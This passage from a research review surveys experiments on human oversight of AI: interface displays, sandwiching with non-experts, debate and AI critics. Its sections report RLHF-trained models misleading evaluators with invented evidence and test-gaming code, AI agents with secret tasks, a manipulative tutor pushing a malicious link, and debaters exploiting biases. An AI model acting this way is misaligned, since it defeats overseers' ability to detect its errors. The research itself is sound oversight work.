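Evidence no longer made a difference. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. When the display left out the confidence score, the drop was smaller and could be due to chance. Routing was still more accurate than the AI, at 87.7 percent, with every display, because even people who saw the most misleading one were more accurate than the AI on those sentences.

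Beginners probably gained from the evidence because they were not yet good at finding it themselves. Once they could find it, the AI mainly offered its judgment, which was worse than theirs on these sentences. The same amount of deference also does more harm as people improve, because more of the answers they give up are right.

A designer should therefore choose the display by comparing the person with the AI on the cases that person will see. A display that works for new staff may need to change after a few months. On sentences where the AI was confident, some of the fuller displays helped people more than evidence alone, but the AI on its own was more accurate than people with any display. If only accuracy matters, the AI could decide those cases itself, and there is little reason to persuade someone to agree with it.

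The experiment doesn't directly show how people respond to harder tasks, because the researchers didn't make any sentence harder. They sorted sentences by the AI's confidence, which mainly reflects how hard a sentence was for the AI. The practice effect comes closest to a change in difficulty for people. People did not learn to ignore the AI's bad judgments as the sentences became easier for them, although the claim about easy tasks might suggest that they would.

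### Splitting advice by type of data

An AI can assess a used car's price from photographs and from specifications such as mileage. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people use its advice better when they can see what each type of data suggests. Each of the 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The overall advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and was right for 75 percent of the cars.

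Some people saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, an explanation in words, or both.

| What people saw | Right decisions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall advice and an explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
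| Overall advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The share of correct decisions, the study's measure of appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent when people saw both explanations and separate verdicts. Explanations had a reliable effect, but the average effect of separate verdicts, 2.2 percentage points, could be due to chance.

Even so, people did not get better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. With both additions, they followed correct advice more often but also rejected wrong advice less often. Their scores rose because there was three times as much correct advice as wrong advice. The same change would have lowered their scores if the AI had been less accurate than they were.

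Showing people the two verdicts separately changed their decisions only when the verdicts agreed. When they did, people rejected wrong advice 25 percent of the time if they could see the agreement and 37.5 percent if they couldn't. Agreement was no reason to trust the overall advice more, because the researchers had chosen cars for which it was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants couldn't know this, and agreement may be a useful sign elsewhere, but both verdicts came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice.

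Dismissing good advice was the larger problem. People rejected right advice in 20.8 percent of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so rejecting advice hurt more than twice as many decisions as it helped. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, since they rejected about 28 percent of the right advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice. But there was more right advice than wrong, so they still rejected right advice more often overall.

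People got 20.8 percent of decisions wrong by rejecting correct advice and another 15.3 percent wrong by following incorrect advice. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have scored 75 percent. A warning to be more sceptical could easily have made their decisions worse. Mishra and colleagues didn't vary difficulty or test anyone without the AI, so it isn't clear how hard people found the task or whether they dismissed more advice on the easier cars.

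### Telling people how sure the AI is

Showing an AI's confidence can help people choose which answers to check, but it may not improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when its confidence was high. Their decisions were no better because they also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about. Routing helped in Jain and colleagues' experiment because people were better than the AI on such cases.

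The wording of an answer can have a similar effect. The same paper reports that hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, without making them more accurate. Hedging can therefore reduce over-reliance while also making people reject more right answers. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than people who saw only its explanation.

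Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. All three groups had average confidence between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 and reported relying on the AI about equally. People were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain, so they noticed its certainty. These self-reports can't show whether the explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

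How people respond also depends on which part of an answer the interface marks as uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words, marks on the relations an answer describes, and a single rating for the whole answer. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting errors. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked words were reliable. The other two displays made people less confident in their final answers.

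Uncertainty marks on relations also led people to open fewer source links and run fewer web searches. The marks may have seemed like a substitute for opening the links. People reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty marks, although they didn't agree with the AI more often. These comparisons are between displays, not between easy and hard tasks, so they can't show whether people ignore warnings more when a question is too hard for them.

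### Adapting help to the person

Since the best display depends on the person and the case, an interface could adapt to both. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where that is likely to improve the decision, which would also annoy them much less. To do this, the system would have to predict both when the AI is likely to be wrong and when the person would notice.

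One option is to choose what the interface shows based on how confident people are in their own first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 answers from 27 people to visual puzzles on which they had first disagreed with the AI. The link between their confidence and their use of the AI's answer didn't clearly differ between two kinds of support, but 27 people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

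Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, propose adapting the AI's responses to the user's expertise. They point out that professionals may not notice when a question falls outside their field, so a prompt to think harder may not help them. In their design, the AI gets a profile of which subjects the user knows well, partly or not at all, and adds more warnings and statements of uncertainty on subjects the user can't judge.

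When Yang and Ma gave a model the profile of a language-technology specialist, it gave warnings on 1 of 30 computing questions and 27 of 30 humanities questions. With a literature professor's profile, it gave warnings on all 30 computing questions and none of the humanities ones. No people took part, so the test shows that a model can adjust its warnings to a profile, but not that the warnings help anyone catch an error. The method also needs an accurate profile, and people often misjudge their own ability. Even an accurate profile can go out of date, as it would have for Jain and colleagues' raters once they had practised.

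## Experiments in which non-experts oversee a model that knows more

The fact-checkers and maze-solvers in the interface experiments could do much of their task without an AI. Sandwiching experiments give non-experts tasks they can do little of on their own, like approving a drug dose with no medical training.

### Three ways for oversight to fail

These experiments provide evidence on whether oversight fails on tasks the overseer couldn't do alone but works on tasks she could. The answer also depends on what counts as failure.

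Researchers need to know both whether overseers score below the deference baseline and how many of the model's errors they miss. An overseer who accepts every answer matches the baseline but misses every error, while one who catches some errors can still fall below it by overturning too many correct answers.

Neither figure shows whether difficulty caused the failures. To find out, researchers also have to test whether people fail on tasks within their competence. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers they could have caught with simple addition, so at least some failures don't come from a lack of knowledge.

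### When people and a chatbot beat both alone

An early sandwiching experiment had an encouraging result. Bowman and colleagues gave people two sets of four-choice questions and an Anthropic chatbot to consult however they liked. The MMLU questions came largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The QuALITY questions were about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, but reading such a story properly takes 15 to 30 minutes.

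| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the deference baseline by about ten points on both sets. The baseline in the table is demanding because the researchers had the model reason through each question 20 times and kept the reasoning that a second model rated best. When they just asked the first model for an answer, it scored 57.2 percent on the exam questions and 59.2 percent on the stories.

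These figures come from only four people per task. A fifth person in each group did so well alone (84 percent on the exam questions, 89 percent on the stories) that the researchers left them out, since a sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the model. Excluding them was reasonable, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers of a more capable model would not. This probably taught them little about the subjects, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average from the first half to the second, but it let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

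With the model's help, participants' confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent on the exam questions and from 38 to 75 percent on the stories. On average, this higher confidence roughly matched their accuracy. But on exam questions where the group's combined vote indicated near certainty, the group was right only 81 percent of the time.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People working with a model can outscore it without being able to tell when it is wrong. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-choice exam questions and guesses the other 57. She gets about 14 of those right by luck, for a total of 57, which is what Bowman and colleagues' participants scored alone. Now suppose she copies the model's answers instead of guessing. If the model is right about 66 percent of the time, whether or not she knows the answer, it gets about 37 of those 57 questions right.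 Without examining any of the model's answers, she scores 80, which is more than the participants scored with its help.

The gain disappears if the model correctly answers every question she knows the answer to. Suppose it still gets 66 questions right, including all 43 that she knows. It then gets only 23 of the other 57 right, so with the same strategy she scores 66, the same as the model alone.

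Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam conversations and found some signs that people mostly answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If most of the gain had come from cross-examining the model, longer conversations might have gone with better answers. But people may also ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't prove that they used this strategy.

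The story questions showed no such pattern, averaging 4.5 messages before both right and wrong answers. Participants had a better way to check the model on these questions: they could ask it for a quotation and look for it in the story. They could understand the story but were short of time, and a quotation saved them time. This kind of help could still work if the model knew more, as long as the evidence for its answer is in a text that the overseer can read.

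### When people know little about the subject

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help them less. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They couldn't consult other sources. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions, and they told participants that it was usually but not always right.

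People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after talking to the model, which was statistically significantly below the 75 percent they would have got by accepting the model's answers. They had been given tactics recommended by Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking about specific facts and restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

Each person had one question that the model answered incorrectly, and 72 of the 192 people (37.5 percent) got it right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their overall score implies that they kept about 82 percent of the model's right answers. According to the formula for an overseer who sometimes rejects right answers, they would have had to correct more than half of the model's errors to match the model's accuracy on its own.

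Even the 72 successes overstate how well people found mistakes. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the person only had to agree with it. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. The remaining 12 included slips, lucky guesses and one case in which the person looked up the answer.

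Looking for contradictions helps an overseer only if the model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4 to 11 percent of cases, although the question contains no new information. If a model backs down as readily from right answers as from wrong ones, the overseer learns nothing from its change of mind. An overseer looking for contradictions would also miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

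Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't. Only the lower score was reliably below the model's 75 percent, but the two groups' improvements over their first answers did not differ significantly. The arguments seemed to help people when the model was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, the arguments raised accuracy on those questions by about 16 points.

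That would be a large effect, but the comparison was unplanned and rests on one question per person. People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general. This made their final probabilities less accurate overall, because the model was right three times in four.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

The online participants in the first study may not have tried very hard, and they could check the model's answers only against the model itself. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues therefore hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each 48 questions over several weeks, paying $17.50 a question. The topics were the same, except that the Lojban questions were about translation instead of grammar. The freelancers saw an answer and a supporting argument from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching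 each question online without AI.

The non-experts were right 74 percent of the time. A randomly chosen half also saw a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One suggestion, for a Lojban translation, was to find out exactly what the word for "cry" meant. This half scored 73 percent, so the lists didn't help. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

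Among the first 67 people, those with the lists did slightly but reliably worse (72 percent versus 74). The disadvantage disappeared among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer and worked under somewhat different instructions. That group was small, so the change may not be due to the money.

The research also made people more confident, on average, in the AI's answer when that answer was wrong, even if they could earn the bonus. Participants gave a probability before seeing the answer, after reading it, and again after twenty minutes of looking for evidence. They did become less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so the research was of some use.

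Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, an AI's wrong legal answer may describe the relevant rule correctly but misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule and confirms it may then trust the conclusion more, even though she hasn't checked how the rule was applied. But a search can also turn up misleading evidence for someone who has never seen the AI's answer, so confirmation bias may not explain all of the increase.

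Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50 and 58. Scores varied much less among people who saw the AI's answers without the lists, with a standard deviation of 4 points compared with 12 among these ten. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled both good and bad participants towards the AI's own score of 75 percent. But the experimenters hadn't assigned the ten people at random, and a few unusually good or bad participants could have produced the wider spread.

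If people with a web browser and 20 minutes could score about 73 percent on their own, the AI was only two points more accurate than they were. Yet they still failed to improve on its answers, which counts against the idea that oversight fails only when the questions are too hard for the overseer.

The lack of improvement is less surprising than it looks. Suppose an overseer's own research is right 73 percent of the time, the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 53 percent of the time. If she knows nothing else, her best option is to side with the AI, which makes her right 75 percent of the time. To do better, she has to know which of her own conclusions are unusually reliable.

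### Nine kinds of task

Both of Recchia and colleagues' studies used obscure subjects and models that are now old. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on nine datasets. They excluded one set of simple factual questions from the main analysis because the AI got 98.3 percent of them right, which left people almost nothing to correct. The table shows the other eight datasets, with the majority vote of three people as the human answer to each question.

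| Task | People | AI | Competence gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need a search (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 17.3 |
| Questions about long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 19.5 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 31.9 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 23.9 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 6.8 |
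| Spotting an AI tutor that manipulates its user (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% | −1.6 |
| Spotting an AI agent with a secret task (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 15.6 |
| Spotting an AI that argues for false answers (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 8.4 |
| All questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 19.0 |

How hard a question is for people is, on its own, a poor guide to whether they should defer to the AI, because the AI may also do badly on it. People got only one in eight of the Humanity's Last Exam questions right, the lowest score on any of the tasks, but the AI did little better, so those who defer to it there will usually be wrong. The gap between people and the AI was larger on the reasoning puzzles, where deferring can double a person's score.

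The human scores also reflect some outside help, since participants could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. They were experienced at rating AI outputs but weren't experts in the subjects, and experts might have done much better on the science questions.

Xu and colleagues tried the confidence-based routing that had raised accuracy by 1.6 points in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Here it raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a difference of about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to establish a gain of that size. Xu and colleagues estimated that it had a 5.4 percent chance of detecting one, barely above the 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no gain.

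Routing questions to people could raise accuracy only on the 8.9 percent of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. People answered 29 percent of the questions the AI missed correctly, compared with 50 percent of all questions, so questions that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for people too. Sending exactly those 8.9 percent to people would still have raised accuracy to 77.8 percent, but the AI's confidence didn't identify them well. On the three deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

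When people avoided the AI's errors, the task was often one they could do themselves. On the factual questions, all 12 of these cases needed only one simple search, while the AI did better when a question required linking several facts. People also didn't need to know more than the manipulative tutor to recognise a familiar kind of trick. They noticed when it was steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links.

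### Showing the AI's two best answers

The researchers next tried to help people with 122 questions on which the AI was unusually unsure. The AI answered 46 of them (37.7 percent) correctly. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's.

| | People alone | People who saw two answers | Difference, in points |
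|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer was right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| AI's own answer was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (could be due to chance) |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance because people gained reliably only when the AI was right. They also report that people adopted an AI suggestion 61 percent of the time when the AI's own answer was wrong. But accuracy on those questions didn't fall, and adopting suggestions isn't over-reliance if people would have done no better without them. Some of the adopted suggestions were also right, since the AI's second answer could be correct when its first was wrong.

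Seeing two answers from the AI seems to have helped people recognise a right answer, but to have done little to help them find one the AI had missed. People seemed to favour the first answer, and on some puzzles and science questions they passed over the second although it was correct. The answers helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long story.

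### Splitting a question into parts

Another way to oversee a hard task is to divide it into parts that a person can manage. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered them all, and sent people the parts where its confidence was below 80 percent. It then combined the answers into a final one. The table shows how many of the same 122 questions each method got right, with people's answers decided by majority vote.

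| Task | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expert science questions | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Deception (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |

Splitting tasks into parts helped most clearly with factual questions that required several separate searches. The improvement on long stories is weak evidence about human oversight, because people received only 0.5 percent of the parts. On expert science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points compared with people alone, but this was a drop from six right answers to one, so the exact figure is unreliable. These questions often require someone to consider several pieces of evidence together, and sometimes the AI answered every part confidently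 and wrongly without sending any to a person.

Splitting did serious harm on deception, getting none of the 17 cases right, although Xu and colleagues' summary describes the result as a gain of zero points. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The AI split the case into ten questions about things like weeds and cats. Each may have been easy to judge, but the AI had left out whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously before a person saw any of them. The researchers suggest telling the AI to ask about the assistant's behaviour instead, but they haven't yet tested this.

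### When wrong answers become more convincing

In all of these experiments, the overseer's judgments had no effect on the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure what happens when developers train a model on such judgments. It compared each of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, using rewards designed to imitate human approval.

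Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward based on judgments of similar answers, and another with a general reward based on which chatbot replies people prefer. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it greatly increased how often people accepted their wrong answers.

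| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | People's overall error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the specific reward, people did worse than chance at judging the trained model's answers. They tried as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that people wrote for them, even when they failed more thorough ones. Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing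 only the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly relied on simple tests.

Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original code that they say made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward the wrong behaviour. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

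This criticism is about how the models came to be misleading, and people still accepted more wrong answers from the trained versions. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates from questions that both versions got wrong, so the questions were no harder to answer, but the wrong answers had become harder to recognise. The figures are therefore still evidence that people miss more errors when checking gets harder, even if they are weak evidence about how developers' usual methods affect a model.

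### Which experiments vary difficulty

To test whether difficulty itself makes oversight fail, researchers would have to make the human's task harder while keeping the AI equally accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this with mazes, but none of the sandwiching experiments did it with questions that require knowledge.

None of these papers isolates the effect of difficulty. Bowman and colleagues compared two datasets that differ in subject, length and time limit. Xu and colleagues used one model throughout, but its accuracy ranged from 19 to 98 percent across datasets, and they chose the questions for their two forms of help by how unsure the AI was, not by how hard people found them. Recchia and colleagues came closer in one respect by keeping the model at 75 percent accuracy in every subject in their first study. But they didn't vary how hard the questions were within a subject, and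 they say that researchers still need to test whether oversight methods keep working as problems get harder. Their two studies also used different models, people and sources of information, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of difficulty.

Wen and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the model, so on questions that both versions got wrong, only the difficulty of checking differed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) varied this difficulty more directly for coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software over many steps. Each of its 36 participants oversaw six tasks, of which two had a hidden defect, two had an obvious one and two had none. The rate at which participants resolved the defects ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Participants who often delegated work to such agents were no better at resolving defects than those who rarely did.

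*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to a task with no single right answer, in which a model writes software requirements for a non-developer. That person may be unable to fully explain what she wants or check whether she got it, so experts judge how well the finished document matches her intentions.

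## Experiments with debate, critics and weaker AI judges

In the sandwiching experiments, people often accepted a wrong answer because they couldn't find what was wrong with it. In a debate, another AI has the job of pointing out the flaws. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and the overseer judges between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

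### How debate could help a judge who can't do the task

Suppose the history teacher must decide whether a patient with failing kidneys can safely take 500 milligrams of a drug twice a day for ten days. The first AI argues that he can and quotes the drug's official leaflet, which gives this as the standard dose. The second AI quotes a later line that halves the dose for anyone whose kidney function is below 30. The patient's is 22. The first AI replies that the leaflet exempts short courses. The second AI then quotes the exemption, which covers only courses of up to three days.

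The teacher could not have found these lines herself or known that they mattered. But to reach a verdict, she only has to see that 22 is less than 30 and that ten days is longer than three. The debate has turned a question that was hard for her to check into an easy one, because she can skip everything the two AIs agree on and judge only the one objection that still stands.

Debate works only if truth is easier to defend than error. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) state this assumption as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an AI trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose its false claims.

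The assumption could fail if the honest debater misses the flaw, if the judge prefers a wrong argument that fits her intuitions, or if the two AIs cooperate to mislead her. It could also fail because some disagreements never reach a step she can judge. If the leaflet didn't mention kidneys and the AIs disagreed about how the body clears the drug, the teacher would again have to choose whichever answer sounded more sensible.

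### Judges who couldn't see the text

The earliest trials of debate with human judges found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text then saw both arguments, but these did not help them choose the right answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

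Michael and colleagues had more success using longer debates and more skilled debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and judges could ask questions and end the debate when they liked.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred would have been right 50 percent of the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40 percent of the time. In about half of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.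 In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78 percent, compared with 80). GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers. The comparison with human debaters is a little rough, because the researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the study.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on similar story questions. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

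When the researchers made the arguments more persuasive, the judge became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a lone consultant. This is probably because the consultants were already good at arguing for right answers, so they mostly improved at arguing for wrong ones. In a debate, the honest side gets more persuasive too. The judge was itself an AI model, so these tests don't directly show how people would respond, but they suggest a risk in any system where people rate one AI's answers and the AI learns to please them.

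### Is a missing text like a missing skill?

As with Bowman and colleagues' story questions, the judges in these trials could understand the stories but hadn't read them, so a genuine quotation could settle a question quickly. A judge who lacks a skill may not be able to use the evidence even when she can see it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only advantage was information. They also expect debate to need evidence the judge can verify, because otherwise a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

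So these trials are good evidence that debate can help an overseer who has no time to read a long contract, but weaker evidence that it can help her judge a proof she can't follow.

Later trials tested people who lacked knowledge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They gave an initial answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. The AIs could cite research.

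Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. When the consultant disagreed with someone's first answer, people switched 75 percent of the time if the consultant was right and 51 percent if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up about half of their correct answers when the consultant disagreed.

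The results also show how people's next steps depended on their confidence in their first answers, which is closely related to how hard a question felt to them.

| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Right answers abandoned, consultancy | Right answers abandoned, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 53.6% | 61.5% | 40.7% | 11.8% |
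| 40–70% | 46.5% | 50.0% | 35.6% | 20.2% |
| 70–100% | 41.9% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 13.1% |

With a lone consultant, people changed their answers more often the less sure they were, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This fits the claim that people rely on advice more when a task feels hard. With a debate, unsure people still corrected many wrong answers but abandoned few right ones. The differences in abandoned answers were statistically significant, but those in corrected answers were not. The top row also has a small sample, only 30 debates and 55 consultancies judging by its percentages.

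Debate helped people with mainstream views more than it helped sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptics, which could be due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden text. The human judges were non-experts who each considered one question about a little-known development in science or technology. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

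Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy. The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks, because the group happened to start below chance and picking new answers at random would have raised its score to about 50 percent. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 could be luck. But a larger pool, which added people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, scored 61.3 percent, so debate probably helped somewhat.

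Judges' confidence after a debate also helped identify accurate verdicts. In the larger pool, people who were at least 75 percent confident were right 74 percent of the time. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

| Trial | Debaters | What judges lacked | Consultancy | Debate |
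|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Knowledge of COVID-19 research | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Knowledge of an obscure topic | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in four of the five comparisons. But judges who lacked knowledge were much less accurate than judges who lacked a text, even though the debaters had improved. Khan and colleagues' judges gained 28 points over people with no help, while Rahman and colleagues' gained 7 over their own first answers. The trials differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to what the judges lacked, but it is what one would expect if debate mainly gives judges evidence they already know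 how to use. Simpler versions of debate had little clear effect. Jain and colleagues' debate display neither helped nor harmed their fact-checkers, and in Recchia and colleagues' first study, the benefit of reading arguments for both answers was uncertain.

A dishonest debater may also be able to win without a good argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates containing arguments that exploited common reasoning biases. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but no kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases. The groups were small, so the comparison between kinds of reasoning is tentative.

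### Critics that point out flaws

Judges may not need a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that on code and logic tasks with AI judges, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique of the answer gave most of the benefit and used less compute.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an AI critic at OpenAI, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, and rewarded CriticGPT for the kind of critiques that programmers rated highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

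CriticGPT also invented more bugs than the human reviewers did. Catching real bugs and inventing false ones are hard to separate, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. When programmers started from the critic's list, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's, but more than those of people working alone.

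A critic can therefore help an overseer catch more wrong answers, while its invented flaws make her reject more right ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers that severely. This comparison slightly favors the critic, because the 24 percent excludes answers in which the critic found no problem, and some people may have believed a false complaint. Still, it suggests that human raters had been approving answers with serious flaws.

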